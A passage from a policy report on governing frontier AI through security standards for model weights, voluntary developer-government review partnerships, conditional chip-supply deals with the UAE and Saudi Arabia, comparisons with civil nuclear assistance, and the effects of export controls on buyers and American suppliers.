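| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
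| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer can start by storing the weights in fewer places, letting fewer employees read them, and limiting how fast data leaves the servers. At one megabyte per second, copying Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would take 32 days, which would give security staff time to notice. Ordinary text answers need far less capacity. The highest level of security requires much more, including networks isolated from the outside world, and RAND's researchers thought no company could reach it without help from national security agencies.

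Most of what outsiders know about developers' security comes from the developers themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted protections against criminal groups and other non-state attackers, a standard close to RAND's third level. It did not claim that these protections would stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels to set security goals for models with dangerous abilities, but the goals do not show what security it has achieved. Developers have good reason not to publish details of their defences, though an auditor with a security clearance could check them in private.

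Protection at the third level would not cover theft by the Chinese and Russian intelligence services, which the US government fears most. Protection against theft is also the area where the 2026 agreements do least. Trump's June order lists it among its aims but gives no agency a specific task in securing developers' weights.

### Speed, knowledge and the limits of the law

Partnerships can start quickly. Anthropic had partners searching for flaws before any agency could have written a rule about Mythos Preview. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026, and recommended starting with voluntary reviews by CAISI.

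The government may also have few alternatives. Collin Hogue-Spears, a manager at the software security company Black Duck, argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. The Commerce Department acted as if it had more power when it restricted Anthropic's models in June, but no court is known to have upheld that view.

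Cooperation also gives officials information. A developer is usually the first to learn that its model can do something dangerous. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that executives may hesitate to tell the government if they expect it to respond with a ban, and defenders would then lose time. A law could require companies to report such discoveries, though officials would still depend on them to look carefully.

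### Companies outside the agreement

Z.ai had no part in Glasswing, and its open release of GLM-5.3 ended much of the advantage that Anthropic had given defenders.

Supporters can reply that the members only need to reach each capability first, because defenders can then prepare before outsiders catch up. That is a fair answer where defenders need only a few months. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider software the easy case, since companies such as Mozilla can patch their own code in weeks. Defences against biological attacks take far longer to build, so an agreement among American companies offers less protection against them unless governments begin the work well before a dangerous model exists.

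### Promises and profits

A company can also change its mind. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. It released Fable 5 the following week. Anthropic can answer that this was not the release it had warned against, because Fable 5 blocked the sensitive abilities. But Anthropic alone decided that the new safeguards were good enough, and within days it was arguing with the government about how well they worked.

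Developers earn money from releasing models, and each knows that a competitor may release first. They can also profit from restricting access. Schneier calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", and Mythos Preview's list price for output tokens was more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company may therefore have reason to exaggerate a model's dangers before release and to play them down afterwards. Independent tests are the best protection against both, if the testers can publish what they find.

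Companies kept some promises. Anthropic had said it would report on Glasswing within 90 days and did so in 45, though it then did not update its ledger for about three months. The government has been no more consistent. On his first day in office, Trump revoked a Biden-era requirement for companies to submit safety tests, and 16 months later his administration was asking for early access to models.

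### Favouritism and consent

Approving an organisation to use a restricted model gives it an advantage over its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A bank or security company that is refused access can fall behind its competitors even if no attacker breaches its systems.

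Officials can also favour one developer over another. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, reportedly because the White House was concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump on AI, says that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan say that a company the government treats unfairly has no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal.

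Companies may also not be consenting freely. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off its best models. OpenAI described its acceptance as voluntary, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration barred the release. The lawyers writing for Mondaq expect the review under the June order to be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that declined could face official scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

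Some pressure may be useful, since companies keep promises more reliably when breaking them has consequences. A licensing law would also exert pressure, but unlike an informal threat, it would specify companies' obligations and let them challenge a refusal. The June order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that wants legal protection for the secrets it hands over must rely on a separate agreement or another law.

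Allowing appeals and publishing the criteria for choosing partners would answer much of this criticism without slowing an urgent review. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body could eventually run projects like Glasswing. That body would then choose the users instead of a company that sells to them, though it would still need the developer's permission to use the model.

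## Partnerships between governments that supply chips on conditions

Washington has tried to settle which foreign countries may hold large numbers of American chips through supply partnerships, a question that agreements with American AI companies leave open. In these partnerships, another country gets chips or models and accepts conditions in return. The conditions usually limit who may use the chips, set security rules for the site and require reports. Washington often also asks the other country to invest in the United States or distance itself from Chinese suppliers.

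Microsoft's deal with the Emirati company G42 in April 2024 had most of these features. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which moved its services onto Microsoft's cloud and promised to remove Chinese equipment. The two companies also gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker the deal and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). In its last days, the administration tried to write the same kind of bargain into a global regulation.

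### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups. The favoured group was the United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by the rule's new control on weights. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo.

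All other countries were in the middle group. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that this put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same category as Yemen. BIS set the limits for these countries in TPP, its measure of computing speed. The table converts the limits into numbers of H100 chips.

| Who receives the chips | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
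|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million in total | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government gives security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion in total | 100,000 |
| One "national validated end user" in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

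A validated end user is a data centre operator that BIS has checked in advance, so its suppliers don't have to apply for a licence each time. BIS had opened this route to data centres in October 2024, and the new rule split it in two. Companies from the middle group could apply for national status, which covered one country. Companies from the favoured group could apply for universal status, which let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the favoured group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

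Suppose a Brazilian cloud company wanted 60,000 H100s. It could not buy them as an ordinary customer, because the order exceeded the allowance for all of Brazil. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that if the company became a national validated end user, it would get its own allowance, and its chips would no longer count against Brazil's. In return, it would have to meet American standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting, ownership and supply chains, and disclose its dealings with the governments and armed forces of China and other embargoed countries. Brazil's government could separately double the national allowance by promising to protect the chips, which would raise it to roughly 100,000 leading chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

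BIS set the allowances for national validated end users so that their clusters would stay about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. The allowance grew eightfold in under three years, so a Brazilian company, for example, could eventually train whatever American companies had trained a year before. The rule restricted where the largest clusters and the weights of the best models could be located, but it did not affect most customers and placed no new restriction on using American models over the internet.

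Even people who liked the design could easily criticise some of its limits. India had the same allowance for ordinary buyers as a country with hardly any data centres. The licence-free quantity was also large enough to abuse. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that a company could set up shell organisations to accumulate chips, and that 30 of them, each buying its full 1,700, would exceed a country's licensed allowance for three years. The paper proposes cutting the quantity to about 300 H100s, dropping the 7% limit and giving countries a clearer way into the favoured group.

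### Why Washington abandoned the rule

The Trump administration said the rule's new requirements would have stifled American innovation, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It also objected to the burden on companies and the damage to diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) describes the rescission as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries.

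The complaints had some basis. Poland and the Baltic states, which support American security policy more firmly than most, were outside the favoured group. CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed the 7% limit. It also thought the control gave developers in the middle group an incentive to publish their models' weights, because published weights were not covered.

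But some countries would have gained from the rule. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for all advanced chips since 2023, and the rule would have let them buy a limited quantity without a licence and given them a published route to much larger quantities. When it was dropped, they had to go back to negotiating case by case.

BIS promised in May 2025 to replace the rule. When it formally repealed the rule 18 months later, it added a control on remote access and a licence requirement for five more countries, but no new system of tiers and caps. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept one of the rule's exceptions, which lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such products. Without this exception, many ordinary steps in the supply chain would need a licence.

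### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump visited the Gulf the week his administration dropped the rule. In Abu Dhabi he announced a partnership built around a five-gigawatt data centre campus. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. G42 would build the campus's first large project, Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a new state-owned AI company.

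American companies also had reason to want these deals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the UAE as the two most competitive countries for data centres, largely because big projects get built fastest there.

Approvals came more slowly than the announcements suggested. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the US government had approved several billion dollars of chips for American-run projects in the UAE, after the Emiratis had made plans to invest the same amount in the United States. In November the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and Humain themselves. The table uses CSIS's conversion, in which one Nvidia GB300 chip counts as about 3.8 H100s. The table also assumes that Microsoft, which reports its chips in equivalents of the older A100, uses BIS's measure of speed.

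| Recipient | Status in November 2025 | Number of chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Already delivered under Biden-era licences | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 6,800 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Approved in September 2025 | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 |
| G42 | Approved | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |
| Humain | Approved | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |

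The first approvals were fairly close to the limits in Biden's abandoned rule, but the preliminary plan would have far exceeded them. G42's approval was larger than the rule would have allowed even a national validated end user by the end of 2025, but less than half the allowance for 2027. If G42's share under the plan were 100,000 GB300s a year, it would receive about 380,000 H100-equivalents annually, more in one year than the rule would have let such a company hold in the UAE at any time up to the end of 2027.

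### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales and has no quotas. The program invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. The government can then provide loans, guarantees and diplomatic help for the packages it selects. The Commerce Department issued its call for proposals in March 2026.

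The program's reasoning is much like that of GovAI, which calls promotion abroad a "third pillar" beside strengthening the American industry and keeping its technology from China. A ministry that runs its services on an American package may later find it costly to switch to a Chinese one. But the order adds few conditions on who may use the chips. Exporters must follow existing export controls, so the program limits spread only as far as those controls do.

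Pax Silica is a group of governments that the State Department brought together in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were early members. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India joined in February. Some members supply chips, memory or equipment and others mainly want to buy them, so the group could become a place to settle the terms of supply. However, its founding declaration is not legally binding and does not entitle any member to a specific number of chips.

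### Conditions the public can and cannot read

The best-known conditions concern money. The White House announced that the UAE would pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was getting. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. When the Commerce Department approved the sales to G42 and Humain, it said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

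The licences that contain those requirements are not public, because American law keeps most information about individual applications confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Chinese companies may rent any of the chips, how often inspectors may visit, whether an American company controls access, or what happens after a violation. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a site's security plan could help thieves, but secrecy about the list of forbidden users or the penalties is harder to defend.

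The AI Diffusion Rule set public terms for every applicant. The terms of the civil nuclear agreement that the United States and the UAE signed in 2009 were also public, and Congress could read them before the agreement took effect. Under that agreement, the UAE gave up uranium enrichment and the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel.

### Whether buyers would turn to China

Supporters of supply partnerships say that selling chips on conditions limits the harmful spread of advanced AI better than refusing to sell them. They assume that a refused buyer would turn to China, that someone can check whether the buyer meets the conditions, and that the supplier keeps its influence after delivery.

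Gulf governments have been willing to deal with China, as Saudi Arabia's investment in Zhipu showed, but China had little to sell them in the quantities they wanted. CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it was at least one to two generations behind in performance and manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total output for 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s, and Chinese customers want all of it. The two approvals for G42 and Humain alone cover chips equivalent to 30% of that output.

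In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for a national AI project. Her ministry withdrew the statement within days, after it drew attention in Washington. The number of chips was modest, but the incident suggests that Malaysia was at least considering an alternative to American chips while it could still buy them.

A buyer that turns to China may still get less capability than an American partnership would have given it. If Saudi Arabia received 35,000 weaker Huawei chips instead of 35,000 GB300s, AI capability would spread less, and China would have 35,000 fewer chips for its own developers. The fear of Chinese competition is therefore a better argument for protecting American sales and influence than for limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. The argument about spread could become stronger if Huawei's production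 grows as fast as in Epoch's optimistic scenario, or if partners receive Chinese chips with no security rules.

Malaysia differs because so much of its demand comes from China. CSIS, using figures from SemiAnalysis, reports that Malaysian data centre capacity was projected to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to 3,500 in 2027, with ByteDance alone expected to lease 628 megawatts. Supplying American chips to those data centres helped ByteDance, a Chinese company, get access to more of the chips that the export controls were meant to deny it.

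### Whether anyone can check the conditions

Chips supplied under the Gulf agreements are easier to check than most exported chips. A few companies hold very large numbers of them at a few sites, often with an American operator that has its own licences to protect. An inspector can count 35,000 GB300s on a single campus much more easily than the same number spread over 50 Malaysian data centres. American staff on site may also notice a missing rack before any official does.

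To learn who uses the chips, the United States needs the operator's customer records and a way to recognise companies that act for someone else, because a count of the chips does not show this. Ownership can be as hard to trace as use. G42 said in 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, but another Abu Dhabi fund reportedly took them over. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and that fund. G42 could therefore meet a condition about its own investments while a fund with the same chairman held the Chinese stakes.

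Malaysia got most of its chips through ordinary sales, with no agreement between the governments about who could rent them, so until November 2026 officials often had no condition to check. The unresolved investigation of Megaspeed shows that officials can be slow even when they suspect an outright breach. Malaysia's export permits, its planned disclosure rules and the customer records that suppliers must now obtain should give officials more information.

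BIS would have to do much of this checking with a small staff. A Carnegie Endowment paper warns that a separate deal with each country would leave officials with dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. A published rule saves some of that work, because applicants know the terms in advance. Officials can follow the two Gulf agreements closely, but they could not do the same with 40.

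### Leverage after delivery

Washington has the most influence before the chips arrive. The UAE waited months for its first approvals and made investment plans in the meantime, so Washington did have leverage. But a government that uses its leverage to obtain investment may have less left for security. The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that trading advanced chips for larger purchases of American soybeans, for example, would be a poor bargain.

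After delivery, the supplier can still withhold the next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI figures cited by CSIS, the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. After four years, a cluster cut off from new American chips would have chips about a quarter as fast as the newest ones. The supplier can also stop repairs and software updates, or tell an American operator to leave. The November 2026 rule also limits how far owners of chips already abroad may rent them to Chinese companies.

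This leverage works better for keeping a host government behind the frontier than for keeping it below a fixed level of capability. Suppose a host seized a cluster of 35,000 GB300s. If each had a peak speed of 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second and ran at 40% of that peak, the cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. The host would fall behind the leaders over the following years, but it would already have the model. A thief who copied model weights stored at the site would not need to keep the chips.

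A host country also gains leverage over the supplier. Once OpenAI and Microsoft depend on Emirati data centres to serve their customers, it will be harder for Washington to cut the UAE off. The promised Emirati investment in the United States makes this harder still, although it also gives the UAE more to lose in a dispute.

Malaysia's response to the new American rule is evidence that a supplier has some influence even without a prior agreement. The Malaysian government quickly told the country's data centres, which depend on future chips, to comply. The United States had this influence because it could refuse the next shipment, as it also could under a partnership.

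### Civil nuclear assistance

Governments have exported nuclear technology on similar terms since the 1950s, and researchers disagree about the results. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civil help makes a weapons programme cheaper and trains the people to run it, so leaders under threat are more tempted to begin.

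Matthew Kroenig drew a narrower conclusion from his own data in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He found the danger in "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing weapons, supplies of weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He did not find the same effect for ordinary civil help, such as a power reactor.

Christoph Bluth, Kroenig and other co-authors challenged Fuhrmann in *International Security* in 2010. Most countries that received civil nuclear help never built a nuclear weapon, and those that wanted one may have sought civil help for that reason. Because the agreements were not assigned at random, it is hard to tell from a statistical link whether the help led countries to pursue weapons or the desire for weapons led them to seek help.

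Nicholas Miller went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. A power programme increases a country's technical ability, but it also attracts attention that makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and it gives foreign suppliers something to withhold. In the mid-1970s, for instance, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States and Canada threatened its supply of reactors.

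Kroenig's distinction also applies to chips, but which exports count as sensitive depends on the danger. If Washington mainly fears that a partner will learn to make advanced chips, then the sensitive exports are chipmaking machines, and finished chips resemble reactors. If it fears that the partner will train a dangerous model, a very large cluster is closer to an enrichment plant, because it can produce the model itself. A smaller cluster that only serves customers would be less sensitive, though the model weights stored there might still be sensitive. The AI Diffusion Rule drew roughly this line, placing few restrictions on small purchases and strict ones on frontier clusters and weights.

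Miller's argument about detection fits the Gulf sites fairly well, since American operators and suppliers will see more of them than of a purely Chinese project. His argument about dependence fits less well, because a reactor needs regular refuelling, while chips keep working for years after the last delivery. Even with fuel, American leverage depended on whether other countries would supply it. The United States stopped fuelling India's Tarapur reactors after a 1978 law tightened its export conditions, and France took over the supply. No rival can replace Nvidia as capably as France replaced the United States, so Washington's position is stronger with chips for now.

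## Whether controls and partnerships support or undermine each other

Washington could ask the UAE to accept security conditions and to invest because it could refuse to supply the chips. Supporters of controls generalise from such cases and say that controls make partnerships possible, since a government that would get the chips anyway has no reason to accept conditions. Critics say that controls destroy partnerships, because a government or company that fears losing its supply will look for another supplier.

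Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the critics' view as "Coercion invites exit". The best precedent for this view is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation satellites. But the European governments remained American allies throughout, and their system, Galileo, offered its first services only in 2016. Countries can move away from an American AI supplier much faster, by downloading an open-weight model.

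Both claims can be true, depending on how well buyers can predict a refusal to supply them. A buyer that knows what conduct would end its supply can bargain over that conduct. The order that closed Fable 5 in June 2026 gave German companies no such opportunity, because none could have kept its access by behaving differently. Chatham House had complained in April about changes in US chip policy, and argued that middle powers should be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control.

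Controls also need partners to work. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues found that when BIS restricted sales to a Chinese company, the company's suppliers outside the United States earned more. ASML sold more machines to restricted Chinese companies until the Dutch government limited its exports several years later.

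### What buyers did after June 2026

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the June order caused a loss of trust that will be hard to repair. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the French president warned European governments against building on models that could disappear overnight.

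These statements show that people saw a risk or a sales opportunity. Z.ai and Rio must have had their models nearly ready, since training one takes more than a day. The French president's warning is better evidence of real concern, but it does not show that any government changed supplier.

Usage figures come closer to measuring what customers do. Software developers use the platform OpenRouter to send requests to hundreds of models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that Chinese models' share of its traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. But ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* dates the 61% to a week in late February, more than three months before the order, and the figure covers only traffic to the ten most popular models. The Chinese models among those ten processed 5.3 trillion of the whole platform's 12.1 trillion tokens that week, or 44%.

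The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* gives an average for 2025. The later figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

| Period | Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Under 2% |
| 2025, average | 11% |
| Late February 2026 | At least 44% |
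| 7 to 13 September 2026 | About 48% |
| 16 to 22 November 2026 | About 53% |

Most of the rise came before June, and Chinese models have led American ones every week since the week ending 3 May. The order may have sped up the change, but these figures are too rough to show whether it did. For instance, Yicai Global's Chinese and American totals for November add up to only 130 of 210 trillion tokens, so they may leave out the less popular models.

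Price explains much of the shift. According to The Decoder, Chinese open models on OpenRouter cost 60 to 90% less, and the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save millions. OpenRouter's chief operating officer attributes much of the Chinese share to agents run by American companies. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from a developer or a large cloud company, and they count tokens rather than revenue. If each Chinese token cost a tenth as much as an American one, the 19 trillion American tokens used that week in November would still have brought in more money than the 111 trillion Chinese ones.

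Engineers in Singapore and the UAE chose to build national models on the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model. The UAE's model, K2-Think, appeared in September 2025 and Singapore adopted Qwen that November, so neither choice was a response to the June order. G42, which helped build K2-Think, was waiting for permission to buy American chips at the time. The UAE evidently saw no contradiction in using Chinese weights while seeking a partnership over American chips.

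Huawei's sales abroad would show whether buyers can replace the chips as well. Huawei was already considering Latin America on the day of the June order, so the idea cannot have been a response to it (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In September it was also exploring Malaysia and Egypt, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026). That month its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not meet even Chinese demand and would send only limited volumes abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Tom's Hardware).

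TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began renting its newest chips to overseas customers on 30 November. Renting spares foreign customers from buying the hardware, but a chip that serves a customer in Cairo cannot serve ByteDance at the same time. Huawei's low foreign sales therefore reflect its shortage of chips and are weak evidence of how many buyers want an alternative to American chips. For now, countries can replace American models much more easily than American chips.

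### What states without a leading developer can do for themselves

Woodward and Rogoyski think only the United States and China are credibly on the way to training frontier models independently. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. They cite projections that a single leading model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. Britain has strong researchers, but Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of its public programme, draws about 5 megawatts. The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, but it must import the chips, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

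Running and adapting existing models costs far less. The table gives their rough estimates.

| What a state can have | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its own capacity to run models | Computers under national control for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control of data | Laws and institutions to protect data and audit AI systems | Modest |
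| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skilled staff | Independent tests, and people who can operate the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

A state that has stored the weights of an open model, and has the chips to run it, can keep essential services going if an American model becomes unavailable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $2 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights on their own computers, since a foreign host can also close its service, and to practise switching to the open model regularly. As a similar precaution, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed American national security agencies to draw their models from diverse suppliers.

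The fallback will usually trail the best closed models, and Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing the next generation. Much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and deciding which patches to install first, does not need the best model, but finding a new flaw before an attacker does may. Woodward and Rogoyski also think a poor country would gain more protection today by improving basic security than by training a model, because attackers still mostly exploit unpatched systems and weak passwords.

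Even Britain cannot buy guaranteed access to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if access ends. This advice does not fit neatly with either the claim that controls and partnerships support each other or the claim that they undermine each other. A government with a good fallback model has less to fear from an American threat to end access, so Washington can demand less in return for access. But that government still wants the better American model and probably needs American chips to run the fallback, so it has reason to reach an agreement.

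### What controls cost American suppliers

The New York Fed study measures what happens to American companies when BIS restricts their Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues matched 732 Chinese companies and institutions on the Entity List and two similar lists to records of who supplies whom, then followed the share prices of 156 American suppliers around 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022. The suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. These are one-off losses of share value spread over many years, not yearly losses of sales. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with those of similar companies.

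The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. Over the next three years, they did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* suggests that foreign companies may avoid American suppliers because they fear future restrictions, which would be evidence that controls drive partners away. But the suppliers may have needed more than three years to find new buyers for specialised products. In a later paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli find that investment funds also sold shares in other American exporters to China, so the costs reached companies beyond the direct suppliers.

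CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* finds no such harm. It compares research spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after each new control. After Huawei joined the Entity List in 2019, spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies. After the controls of October 2022, it rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others. No company affected by the Huawei listing told investors that the listing had made it less innovative.

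The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. A company can lose share value and still spend more on research, and the New York Fed study found no significant fall in capital spending. That study covers every industry, while CSIS looks only at chip companies. The 2022 controls affected companies that sold AI chips and the machines to make them, just as demand for both was rising rapidly. Their research budgets would probably have grown faster than other chip companies' anyway, and might have grown even more with unrestricted Chinese sales. CSIS also took its 30 companies from a share index as it stood in September 2024, so its sample would exclude any company that had shrunk enough to leave the index.

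Companies' own statements need more caution, because companies that lose sales want looser controls. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge in May 2025 for H20 chips it could no longer sell to China. A year later Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The charge is firmer evidence, since Nvidia had to justify it to auditors and investors. Nvidia later made some licensed sales to China, and Beijing's decision to keep most H200s out caused part of its losses.

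In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) models a much more drastic policy, an end to all chip trade with China, for a think tank that wants few chip controls. She estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Mainland Chinese companies would gain $9 billion of this, and companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion. If those four governments joined the controls, their companies would have to give up much of that gain.

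Some American losses would have come even without controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that China was already trying to replace foreign chip suppliers before the United States began its current series of restrictions in 2018. The controls probably made Chinese customers more willing to accept Huawei's chips, but nobody has separated that effect from that of Beijing's own policy.

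### One model, three ways to release it

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 March that can write working attacks on common browsers. Five months later, a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, about the same gap as between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The US government could require a licence for every foreign user, the developer could release the model first to selected defenders, or they could do both. In each case, ordinary customers get a version with safeguards. The staged release reaches the public on 1 June. The table assumes that the developer can check its users' nationality.

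| Who gets access | Licence requirement only | Staged release only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| American defender chosen as a partner | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Allied defender chosen as a partner | When licensed | 1 March | 1 March if exempt, otherwise when licensed |
| Ordinary American customer | 1 March | 1 June | 1 June |
| Ordinary allied customer | When licensed | 1 June | From 1 June, when licensed |
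| Anyone who downloads the Chinese model | 1 August | 1 August | 1 August |

If a licence requirement is the only control, law-abiding foreigners wait longest for the model. A criminal in Ohio can open an account on the first day, and a foreign spy can try to get one through an American front company. American defenders therefore get no head start on attackers at home, and allied defenders may face an attacker who has access while they wait for a licence. The developer's foreign staff may also lose access. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading developers at up to 70%, though this includes citizens and permanent residents. If the developer cannot check nationality, everyone loses access to the model, as happened in June.

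A staged release delays the criminal in Ohio by three months and gives partners that time to find and fix flaws. They then have two more months before attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. Because the developer selects partners for what they protect, it can include allied defenders from the start. Those it leaves out are still at a disadvantage, and in Project Glasswing the main expansion abroad came eight weeks after launch. The partners' head start would also shrink to one month if a competing American company put a similar model on general sale on 1 April.

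Adding a licence requirement for all comparable models would stop that competitor from selling abroad without permission and make it a crime for a partner to pass access to an unlicensed foreign user. But an export control would not stop the competitor from selling to the criminal in Ohio. To prevent that, the government would need the competitor's agreement or a new domestic law.

If a licence requirement is combined with the staged release, the effect on allies depends on who is exempt. When the Commerce Department partly reopened Mythos 5 on 26 June, it approved only American companies and federal agencies. A similar list would leave an allied power company worse off than under the staged release alone. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to prepare exemptions in advance for allied cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident response teams. Those defenders could then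 start work on 1 March, while other foreign users still needed a licence.
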